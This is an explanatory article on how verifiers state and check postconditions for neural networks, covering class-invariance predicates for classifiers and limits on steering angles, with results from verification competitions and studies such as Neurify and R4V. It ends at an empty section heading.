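# Postconditions in neural-network verification: stating what a network's output must satisfy over a set of inputs

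## What is a postcondition on a network's output?

In neural-network verification, a postcondition is a condition that a network's output must satisfy for every input in a stated set. The user specifies both the set and the condition, and a program called a verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input that breaks it. For an image classifier, the condition might be that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. For a network that steers a car, it might be that the steering angle stays within a few degrees of a chosen value.

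According to the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), researchers first tried to verify networks in the early 2000s, mostly for aircraft systems. The subject became more urgent around 2014, when it became clear that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a network gives it. Such changes can arise by accident as well as through an attack. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore want engineers to analyse networks with mathematical rigour before relying on them where safety is at stake.

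### The network as a function

A trained network is a function N that takes a vector of n real numbers and returns a vector of m real numbers. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, n is 784, one number for each pixel. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds this function from a graph in which each node performs one operation. Some nodes multiply their inputs by fixed constants and add the results. Others apply an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

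A classifier returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then apply softmax, a function that turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a condition on which class scores highest means the same thing for the logits and the probabilities. A regression network returns a quantity instead of a choice of class. For example, a driving network of this kind takes in a camera image and returns a single number, the steering angle, so m is 1.

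Real networks are too large to follow by hand, but the following one is not. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and three classes, A, B and C:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

A = h1 + h2, B = h1 − h2 + 1, C = h1 − 1

On the input (1, 0) both hidden nodes take the value 1. The scores are then A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and the network's answer is A.

### Preconditions, postconditions and where they come from

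The precondition P is a true-or-false condition on an input, and the inputs that satisfy it make up the family of inputs. The postcondition Q is a true-or-false condition on an output. Together they give the claim that a verifier has to settle:

for every x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

The claim covers only inputs in the family. The network's output must satisfy the postcondition for every one of them, so a single failure, even among infinitely many successes, makes the claim false.

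Users often build the family around a single input, called the seed. With (1, 0) as the seed of the small network, let each coordinate move by at most 0.2. P(x) is then 0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.2 and −0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.2, and Q might be "A has the highest score". This is a case of local robustness, the property researchers have studied most. It requires the network to assign a fixed reference label to every input within a chosen distance of the seed. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) use the class the network assigns to the seed as the reference label. The label can also come from a human, in which case the property already fails at the seed if the network misclassifies it.

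Properties are called "local" in contrast to global properties, which cover the network's whole input domain. Leofante and colleagues trace automated verification back to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella about a global property: a network's single numerical output must stay in an interval [a, b] as long as the input stays within prescribed limits. A limit on a steering angle has the same form. Networks at that time had only tens of activation functions.

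The pattern comes from the logic of ordinary programs. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. R is now called the postcondition. Hoare credited the rules for proving such statements essentially to Robert Floyd, who had applied them to flowcharts. Albarghouthi writes the version for networks as {precondition} r ← f(x) {postcondition}, where a call to the network f replaces the program.

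Hoare tried his notation on a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition requires that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. He called it a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness. It doesn't guarantee that the program stops, and when y = 0 the program subtracts zero forever. Feed-forward networks always stop, since their graphs have no loops and every run takes a fixed number of steps. But a network can still satisfy a postcondition without being correct. A useless network that answers A to every input satisfies "A has the highest score" on any set of inputs.

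### What a verifier can answer

A verifier takes the network, P, Q and usually a time limit, and has three possible outcomes. It may prove the claim for the whole family. It may find a counterexample, an input in the family whose output violates Q, which anyone can check by running the network once. Or it may return "unknown" or run out of time, leaving the claim neither proved nor disproved.

For the small network's family, the correct verdict is "proved". Class B's score comes closest to class A's at the corner (0.8, 0.2), where the scores are 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0 for C. If each coordinate may move by 0.3 instead, the verdict changes because (0.7, 0.3) is a counterexample, with scores of 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B.

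Searching through many inputs can find counterexamples like this one, and adversarial attack programs do so quickly. But as Brix and colleagues stress, a failed attack does not prove that the postcondition holds, because it leaves most of the family of inputs untried. Verifiers also check whether there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false, so they report results in terms that confuse newcomers. "SAT", for satisfiable, means that such an x exists and the postcondition fails, while "UNSAT" means that the postcondition holds.

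A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every claim. Many tools use bound propagation, which passes the whole family of inputs through the layers together and computes a range that contains every possible output. If every value in that range satisfies Q, the claim holds. But the range is usually wider than the true set of outputs, so a value in it that violates Q may be one the network never produces.

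Zhang and colleagues call this last case a false alarm. The usual remedy is branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter ranges for each. For networks with ReLU activations, the splitting must end after finitely many steps, so the method is complete in theory. But the number of cases can grow so fast that the verifier reaches its time limit long before it finishes.

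*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes entries that differ in soundness and completeness. SuperSimple is incomplete by design. It first attacks the network, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither gives a verdict. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation and reports "UNSAT" if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may extend further. The competition's scoring penalises wrong verdicts much more than missing ones. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect verdict loses 150.

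### How it differs from test accuracy and from a training loss

Test accuracy is the share of a fixed list of examples that a network labels correctly. It estimates what *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) calls risk: the probability of a wrong label, weighted by how often each kind of image turns up. Risk can be low even if the network fails on some rare inputs. A postcondition must hold for every input in its set, however unlikely, but it does not constrain the network's output on inputs outside that set.

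The competition report gives both accuracy and certified accuracy for the same networks. One network classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and labels 83.54% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that no permitted change alters the label. That share is 66.04% when each colour value can change by up to 2/255 of its full range. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images, and 6.58% of the runs timed out.

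A wider version of the network has a higher test accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. It may still be more robust than the narrower network, because its timeouts come to 14.33%. If all the claims that timed out were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower network.

A training loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the network's constants to reduce it. A common choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right class. If A is the right class for the small network, the loss is 0.41 at the seed (1, 0), 0.70 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.90 at (0.7, 0.3). Somewhere between the last two points, the answer flips from A to B and the postcondition goes from true to false,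 but the loss just keeps rising. This smoothness makes the loss useful for training, but it also means that no particular value of the average loss guarantees that the class stays the same across a family.

Certified training aims to make a network robust, and both CIFAR-10 networks above were trained this way. A verifier still had to check them image by image, and for about a third of the images or more, it did not prove that the network would give the right label.

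### Why users settle for partial demands

For some programs, a postcondition can specify the whole task. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. The factorial has a mathematical definition, so the postcondition could state exactly what the routine should return. Nobody has such a definition for "this image shows a cat", and if one existed, there would be little reason to train a network for the job.

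Huang and colleagues also say that image classification in self-driving cars has no formal specification "in the usual sense". Ideally, the network would agree with a human observer on every image. They represent the human's judgement as a function, f, which the network only approximates from a finite number of labelled examples. Nobody can write out f, so a verifier cannot compare the network, N, with it.

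A weaker postcondition avoids the difficulty of defining what a cat looks like. It requires the network to assign the same class to every image in a region around a given image, on the assumption that a human would also give all those images the same label. Because it needs no description of the class, this postcondition suits almost any classifier. The user is responsible for the assumption, since a verifier cannot check whether people would still see a cat in every image in the region. The postcondition also doesn't establish that the class is correct, unless a human has labelled the original image.

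Similarly, no formula gives the correct steering angle for every camera image, but an engineer can require the angle to stay within a limit. A network that breaks the limit is faulty, whatever the correct angle would have been.

Partial postconditions can be more specific where experts know the task well. For example, the ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision by scoring five options, and the option with the lowest score is chosen. Albarghouthi describes a property that applies when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast. The score for doing nothing must then be below 1,500. This postcondition is still partial, because a score can be below 1,500 without being the lowest of the five. Albarghouthi is among the verification researchers who think that choosing a postcondition is harder than proving it.

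## How is "the class stays the same" written as a predicate?

A classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. If there are m classes and c is the required one, "the answer is c" therefore means that the score of c beats each of the other m − 1 scores:

s_c > s_j for every class j other than c.

All m − 1 inequalities must be true at once. For the small network of the previous section, with A as the required class, there are two:

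A > B and A > C.

Both are linear, since each only subtracts one score from another and compares the result with zero. The difference A − B is called the margin of A over B, and class invariance requires every margin to stay positive across the family of inputs.

In this network the margins are easy to work out:

A − B = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2 + 1) = 2h2 − 1

A − C = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − 1) = h2 + 1

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the second margin is always at least 1 and A always scores higher than C. A scores higher than B when h2 is greater than 0.5, which happens exactly when x1 − x2 is greater than 0.5. If each coordinate of the seed (1, 0) can move by 0.2, x1 − x2 never falls below 0.6 and the postcondition holds. If each can move by 0.3, x1 − x2 can fall to 0.4, and the postcondition fails at the counterexample (0.7, 0.3).

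Image classifiers usually have more classes, and so more inequalities. CIFAR-10 needs 9, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) needs 99, and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes) needs 199. The postcondition fails if any other class overtakes the required one. A verifier can prove the inequalities one at a time, because the postcondition holds if each inequality holds for the whole family of inputs.

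*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Ray and colleagues, 2021) gives a short grammar for conditions on outputs. Each basic condition compares one output with another, or with a constant, using <, ≤, > or ≥. The user combines these conditions with "and" and "or". Stating that the class stays the same requires only ">" and "and".

### Ties

Albarghouthi defines a network's answer as the position of its largest output and assumes there are no ties. The assumption is harmless in a definition, but a set of inputs can easily contain a tie. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so if the answer is A at one input and B at another, A must tie with another class at some point on the line between them.

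When each coordinate can move by up to 0.25, the small network has a tie at the corner (0.75, 0.25), where A and B both score 1.5. A scores higher at every other input in the family. This one point makes the postcondition fail if the predicate is A > B, but the postcondition holds if the predicate is A ≥ B.

If A and B tie, the class the user sees depends on the software. Many programs return whichever tied class comes first in the list, so the answer would be A only if A is listed before B. The strict inequality is safer because it guarantees A under any tie-breaking rule. Albarghouthi also uses it in an example with two classes, cat and dog, where the postcondition is r1 > r2.

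Near-ties also cause trouble because two programs that run the same network can round their arithmetic differently. VNN-COMP therefore has a special rule for counterexamples very close to the boundary.

### Why the logits are enough

Softmax turns the score s_i into the probability exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k), where the sum runs over all the classes. The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

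p_A / p_B = exp(A − B).

This ratio is greater than 1 exactly when A is greater than B. At the seed, the small network's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, in the same order.

Leaving softmax out also makes verification easier. The rest of the small network consists of linear operations and ReLUs, which a verifier can represent exactly with linear constraints. Linear constraints can't represent a curve exactly, so Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid, a curved activation function, in a row of boxes, which can cause false alarms. The exponentials in softmax have the same problem.

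The shortcut works only for a softmax at the end of the network. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, also use softmax in their inner layers. There the values matter as well as their order, so the verifier has to account for them. A postcondition that sets a minimum confidence also depends on the values of the scores, not just their order.

### Which label counts as "the same"?

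Albarghouthi expresses robustness to a brightness change using two runs of the network, one on the changed image and one on the seed, and requires both to give the same class. Since the seed is fixed, a user can run the network on it once and use the resulting class as c in the inequalities. A human label can be used instead without changing the form of the inequalities.

The choice between the predicted class and the true class makes no difference if the network classifies the seed correctly. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe a benchmark that ensures this. Its designers took the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and, for each network, discarded those it misclassified. The network then had to classify each remaining image correctly when each colour value changed by up to 2/255 or 8/255, depending on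 the network.

When the network misclassifies the seed, the predicate depends on whether the reference class is the human label or the network's own answer. Suppose a person labels the input (1, 0) as B, but the small network classifies it as A. Using the human label gives the predicate B > A and B > C, which already fails at the seed. Using the network's answer gives A > B and A > C, which a verifier can prove for changes of up to 0.2.

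The network's own answer is still useful when an image has no label, as with most images a car's camera records on the road.

### Two objections to class invariance

In the example above, if B is the right label for the whole family, the network misclassifies every input in it, yet the verifier still returns "proved". Greater robustness around that seed would only extend the mistake to more inputs.

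The other objection concerns the useless kind of network mentioned earlier, which gives every input the same answer. Adding 10 to A's score turns the small network into one of these. The margins become 2h2 + 9 and h2 + 11, which are positive for every input, so class invariance holds on any family.

Human labels don't remove this problem if all the instances require the same class, as they do in safeNLP, a text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition. Its two networks classify sentences that another model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. One network deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other with medical queries. Every instance is built from a sentence in the "positive" class and requires the answer "positive" throughout a box around that sentence's list of numbers. A network that always answered "positive" would pass all 1,080 instances,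 whereas the real networks passed 418 and failed 662.

The usual reply to both objections is to report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the network labels it correctly and a verifier proves class invariance. Suppose there are ten test images, four of them in class A. An ordinary network labels eight correctly. Of those, the verifier proves class invariance for five, finds counterexamples for two and runs out of time on one. It also proves class invariance for one of the two mislabeled images. A constant network labels all ten images A.

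| | Ordinary network | Constant network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Class invariance proved for the network's own answer | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Certified accuracy | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The constant network has a perfect score in the middle row but falls slightly behind on certified accuracy. The gap is small because four of the ten images belong to the only class it predicts. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common in the test set, a constant network could score no more than 10%. If 95% of a test set belonged to one class, it could reach 95%. Certified accuracy therefore answers the second objection well only when the test set has a reasonable mix of classes.

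It also shows how much harder the task becomes as the family grows. For changes of up to 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network in the competition report has a test accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Both are far lower than the earlier figures for a network of the same design with changes of up to 2/255. Timeouts account for only 1.34% of the test images at 8/255, so for at least 20% of the images, the network gives the right label but the verifier found a permitted change that makes it wrong.

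### "This class must never be chosen"

Sometimes the user knows which answer would be wrong but has no single right answer in mind. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot with an obstacle on its right. The robot's network should not choose "right", but "left", "forward" and "backward" may all be acceptable. This kind of postcondition needs no seed or reference label.

An engineer can set the same kind of requirement for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but there the lowest score wins, not the highest. Call the five scores N for doing nothing, L and R for left and right, and SL and SR for strong left and strong right. The network advises doing nothing when

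N < L and N < R and N < SL and N < SR.

Now suppose an engineer wants to rule out doing nothing when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. At least one other option must then score lower:

N > L or N > R or N > SL or N > SR.

The "and" has become "or", which makes the postcondition more permissive. The advice can change from strong left to strong right within the family, provided it is never "do nothing". But a verifier can no longer treat the inequalities separately. Strong left may score lower than doing nothing in only one half of the family, and strong right in only the other half, so that neither inequality holds throughout even though the postcondition does. The strict sign is again the cautious choice, because the software might choose to do nothing if there is a tie for the lowest score.

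An engineer used to image classifiers, where the highest score wins, might write N < L or N < R or N < SL or N < SR to prevent "nothing" from winning. In ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, this only prevents "nothing" from being the least favoured option. Every output that advises doing nothing satisfies it, so a verifier could prove the postcondition for a network that gives the advice the engineer wanted to forbid.

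Other ACAS Xu requirements specify which option the network should choose. For instance, if another aircraft approaches from the left, the network should choose a right turn. As with the ban on doing nothing, the required answer comes from knowledge of flying, not from the network's output on a seed.

Ladner and colleagues describe 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, and ten properties to verify. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. When researchers first tried these instances, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47.

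### What verifiers can prove for image classifiers

Image classifiers are harder. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, on three of the 2026 benchmarks. The radius is the largest permitted change to each colour value. The first two rows give it as a fraction of the full range, while the traffic-sign benchmark uses whole numbers.

| Benchmark | Networks | Radius | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
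|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 6 convolutional networks of 7 layers | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 2 networks, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 3 networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who propose benchmarks often choose difficult cases, so these are not success rates for typical images. For certified training, the proposer picked ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. It had left three of each ten unsolved after 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed only six minutes per instance on average. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that simple bound propagation could prove. They also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, which explains the zero in the "violated" column.

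This filtering also makes one result hard to judge. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and no other tool produced a counterexample. But with the known counterexamples removed, the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier, according to its description in the competition report. ACT also received penalties for ten results on other benchmarks. Until someone confirms its extra proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

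The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is nearly 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances allow only a single pixel to change, so the set of inputs is much smaller.

For two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 instances, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 unsolved. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, also found 33 counterexamples but proved none of the instances. Here too, the proposers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could prove, so the rest required more elaborate methods.

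The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging, because no tool proved that the class stays the same for any image in the benchmark, even at the smallest radius. The networks restrict most of their internal numbers to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. Their test accuracies on German road signs are 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54%. The benchmark uses only three images per network, each at five radii, which is too few to tell how the networks would do on signs in general.

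## How is a limit on a steering angle written?

A classifier's postcondition only has to specify which class must score highest, but a steering network returns a single number, so the user has to specify which numbers are acceptable. Below, s is the steering angle in degrees, negative to the left and positive to the right.

### Four forms of the predicate

A fixed interval is the simplest form. It takes two linear inequalities:

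s ≥ l and s ≤ u.

A user who cares about only one side can drop the other inequality. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give a toy example of a one-sided limit for a drone. The network takes the distance x to an intruder and the angle y of its approach, and returns the steering angle s = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y). The postcondition is s < 20 when x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5. Both sums are positive for these inputs, so s equals x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, and the postcondition holds.

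As with ties between classes, the choice between < and ≤ can affect the verdict. The paper uses both versions of the limit, s < 20 and s ≤ 20. For this network, the simplest bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove either version. Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes narrows the range to between 2 and 20, which proves s ≤ 20 but not s < 20. The difference has no physical importance, so ≤ is the more practical choice here.

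A fixed interval takes no account of the road. Limits that suit a straight road forbid the steering that a sharp bend needs. The user can instead centre the interval on a reference value r and allow a tolerance t on each side:

|s − r| ≤ t, which means s ≥ r − t and s ≤ r + t.

The reference value r can be the network's output on the seed image or the angle a human driver chose when the camera took that image. In both cases r is constant before the verifier starts, so the inequalities stay linear.

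The last form keeps only a coarse direction. With a threshold θ, the three directions are:

left: s < −θ

straight: s ≥ −θ and s ≤ θ

right: s > θ

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, used such thresholds on data from Udacity, an online-education company that ran a contest in predicting steering angles from camera images. Their threshold works out to 3.75 degrees, which puts 70% of the images in "straight" and 15% in each of the other two directions. They then trained networks to return a score for each direction instead of an angle. The postcondition for such a network is ordinary class invariance.

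The same output can satisfy some of the four forms and violate others. Suppose the network returns 3 degrees on a seed image where the driver steered 9. Let the fixed interval run from −15 to 15, the tolerance be 10 and the threshold be 3.75. The last three columns show the result when a changed image produces an angle of −2, 6 or 14.

| Predicate | Permitted angles | s = −2 | s = 6 | s = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
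| Fixed interval | −15 to 15 | holds | holds | holds |
| Network's own output ± 10 | −7 to 13 | holds | holds | fails |
| Recorded angle ± 10 | −1 to 19 | fails | holds | holds |
| Same direction as the network's own output | −3.75 to 3.75 | holds | fails | fails |

If the direction came from the driver's angle instead, the required answer would be "right", and the network would already fail at the seed.

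Proving a tolerance around either the recorded angle or the network's answer on the seed also proves a looser one around the other. If every output is within 10 degrees of the recorded angle, every output is also within 20 degrees of the network's answer on the seed. In the other direction, the 6-degree gap between the network's answer and the recorded angle adds to the tolerance, so proving 10 degrees around the network's answer guarantees only 16 around the recorded angle. To guarantee 10 around the recorded angle, the user would have to prove 4 around the network's answer.

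Directions don't convert in this way, because whether a change in angle alters the direction depends on how close the angle is to a threshold. One of Chernikova and colleagues' attacks moved a network's output by only 2 degrees, from −4.25 to −2.25, which changed the direction from "left" to "straight" under their threshold. A change from −4 to −50 degrees would leave the direction as "left".

Their direction classifiers also differed greatly in how easily an attack could change the predicted direction. For one network, the attack could change the prediction for any test image to either of the other directions with a total change of 0.82, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, while the other network required 121. Spread evenly over a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, a total change of 0.82 is less than 1/255 of the full range per colour value.

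### Units

Networks often return a steering angle in some unit other than degrees. Chernikova and colleagues report that the angles in Udacity's driving log had already been multiplied by 1/25. The scaled values run from −2.05 to 1.9, which corresponds to about −51 to 48 degrees. A tolerance has to use the same unit as the output:

| Unit of the output | 10 degrees | 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 10 | 30 |
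| Radians | 0.175 | 0.524 |
| Multiples of 25 degrees | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A verifier works on numbers without units, so it can't detect a limit written in the wrong unit. If the user writes a tolerance of 10, meaning degrees, for a network whose outputs are in radians and stay between −2.05 and 1.9, no output can violate the postcondition, and the verifier reports "proved". The opposite mistake, a tolerance of 0.175 radians on an output in degrees, is easier to notice because the verifier soon returns a counterexample in which the angle has barely changed. Users can guard against both mistakes by running the network on a few images with known angles before writing the limit.

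The meaning of the limit also depends on whether the angle is measured at the steering wheel or the road wheels. According to *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the angles in the Udacity data are those of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the road wheels, and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, 30 degrees at the steering wheel puts the car on a circle with a radius of about 77 metres. Thirty degrees at the road wheels gives a radius of under 5 metres, which is about as tightly as a car can turn.

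### An early test with a 30-degree limit

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced a verifier called Neurify and tried it on DAVE, a steering network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design. DAVE had 10,276 ReLUs, took a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels and returned one angle. The postcondition required that angle to stay less than 30 degrees from the original angle, which Shriver, Xu and colleagues take to be the network's own output on the seed.

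The test used ten random images from the Udacity data and allowed an hour for each case. In the table, "each pixel" means every colour value could change independently by up to the given amount, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A brightness change shifts all the values by the same amount, and a contrast change multiplies them all by a factor between 1 and the number shown.

| Change | Size | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
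|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Each pixel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness | 80 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Brightness | 90 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Brightness | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
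| Contrast | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Of these 150 cases, Neurify proved 44, found counterexamples in 64 and ran out of time on 42. Twenty of the proofs concern contrast changes of at most 1%. With pixel changes of up to 10, the limit failed on all ten images when the pixels could change independently, but held on all ten when they had to change by the same amount.

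The paper also tested a cap on the sum of all the pixel changes. Across all four kinds, it reports 220 cases, of which 80 were proved, 82 were violated and 58 timed out. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) counts only 200, with 50 of each kind, so the results for individual sizes are safer to rely on than the totals.

A limit of 30 degrees rules out very little in ordinary driving. If the network steers 10 degrees to the right on the seed, it may steer anywhere from 20 degrees left to 40 degrees right on the other images, so a proof doesn't guarantee that the car turns in the correct direction.

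The limit is loose compared with the recorded angles. Chernikova and colleagues report a mean of almost zero and a standard deviation of 0.27 in scaled units, or 6.75 degrees. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at least 94% of the recorded angles must be within 30 degrees of straight ahead. A network that always steered straight ahead would be within 30 degrees of the driver's angle on all those images, and it would pass on every image if the limit were measured from its own output instead.

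The counterexamples are more informative than the proofs. On at least seven of the ten images, changing each colour value by at most 5 could change the steering angle by 30 degrees or more, which is more than any sensible limit would allow.

### Ten degrees around the driver's angle

Shriver, Xu and colleagues reduced the limit to 10 degrees to make it "more realistic for the problem domain". For DAVE-2, they also replaced the network's own output with the recorded angle so that they could check many versions of the network against the same postcondition.

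The tool R4V makes a network easier to verify by removing layers and training the smaller network to imitate the original. The test used ten images, with each colour value free to change by up to 2. On the full DAVE-2, with 82,669 neurons, Neurify returned "unknown" for all ten after an average of about 5.6 hours each. Because Neurify crashed on some runs, this was the best of up to five attempts. R4V then removed five layers, the same ones that Neurify's developers had removed by hand for their own test. On the resulting network, Neurify proved all ten properties in about 41 minutes each.

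The table shows other versions from the same study. The error is the mean squared difference between a version's outputs and the original's.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Error | Result on ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
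| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved |

Removing 1.5% of the neurons let Neurify prove all ten cases it had previously left unknown, but a version with even fewer neurons was harder to verify. As with image classifiers, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. R4V doesn't guarantee that a smaller network behaves like the original, so the proofs apply to a car only if it runs the version that Neurify checked.

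The version with 11 neurons suggests that the postcondition is too weak. If its error is in the same scaled units as Chernikova and colleagues' figures, it is hardly better than a network that always returns the average angle, whose error would be about 0.27², or 0.073. Yet it passed all ten tests. At least 70% of recorded angles are within 3.75 degrees of straight ahead, so a network can easily meet a tolerance of 10 degrees on most images without using any information from them.

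The results are also hard to reconcile with those from 2018. A network that stays within 10 degrees of the recorded angle stays within 20 degrees of its own output on the seed, so it must also pass the 30-degree test. But for pixel changes of up to 2, Neurify proved only one case in ten in 2018, compared with all ten for R4V's network with the same layers removed. The two networks were trained differently, which may explain the gap, and a difference in units would also explain it.

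A study by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer suggests that many of the unresolved claims were false. They tested the 50 pixel-change properties from the Neurify test on both the small and the full DAVE networks, allowing an hour for each of the 100 cases. Verifiers found 33 violations. Attack programs and a random search together found 82, including all 33, so at most 18 of the 100 claims can be true. The best single attack disproved 74.

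### Steering and a second output

DroNet, a network that flies a drone, takes one camera image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* describes how it learned to steer from images taken from a car and to predict collisions from images taken from a bicycle.

 
The two tasks share most of the network's layers and separate only at the end, according to *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2021).

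With two outputs, a user can make the steering limit depend on the predicted danger. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer give this example, where p is the probability of collision:

if p ≤ 0.1, then s ≥ −5 and s ≤ 5.

The part after "if" looks like a precondition, but p is an output, so the whole statement belongs in the postcondition. It is equivalent to:

p > 0.1, or (s ≥ −5 and s ≤ 5).

An output with s = 7 violates the postcondition if p = 0.04 but satisfies it if p = 0.3. If the network computes p by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, the user can replace p ≤ 0.1 with the condition that the raw score is at most −2.20. This removes the sigmoid from the verification problem, as with softmax.

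Most attack programs look for a change of class, so they can't handle this predicate directly. The documentation of the verification toolkit DNNV, in DNNV's *Property Reduction*, explains how to convert it. A violation needs a low p together with an angle that is either too far left or too far right, which gives two separate problems. For the left-hand problem, the program adds a few nodes to the end of the network to produce two new scores:

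first score = ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(s + 5), second score = 0

With p = 0.04 and s = −3, the first score is 2, which is higher than the second. With p = 0.04 and s = −7, both scores are 0, and the tie counts as a violation. The steering limit therefore becomes a two-class problem in which the first class must always have the higher score. Since an angle of exactly −5 is allowed, the program shifts the limit by the smallest step possible in the computer's number format.

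Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer tested ten postconditions of this kind on DroNet, each with its own range for p and its own steering limit. Two attack programs found violations of all ten. The verifiers in the study couldn't run on DroNet because they didn't support its residual blocks, which add a layer's input to a later result. The inputs were all greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels, including random noise, so the counterexamples need not resemble anything a drone's camera would record.

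The postcondition has weaknesses too. A network that always reported a collision probability above 0.1 would satisfy it at any steering angle. A good network might also violate it on a road that is clear of obstacles but bends, because following the bend may take more than 5 degrees of steering.

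## How is the predicate written in a file that a verifier can read?

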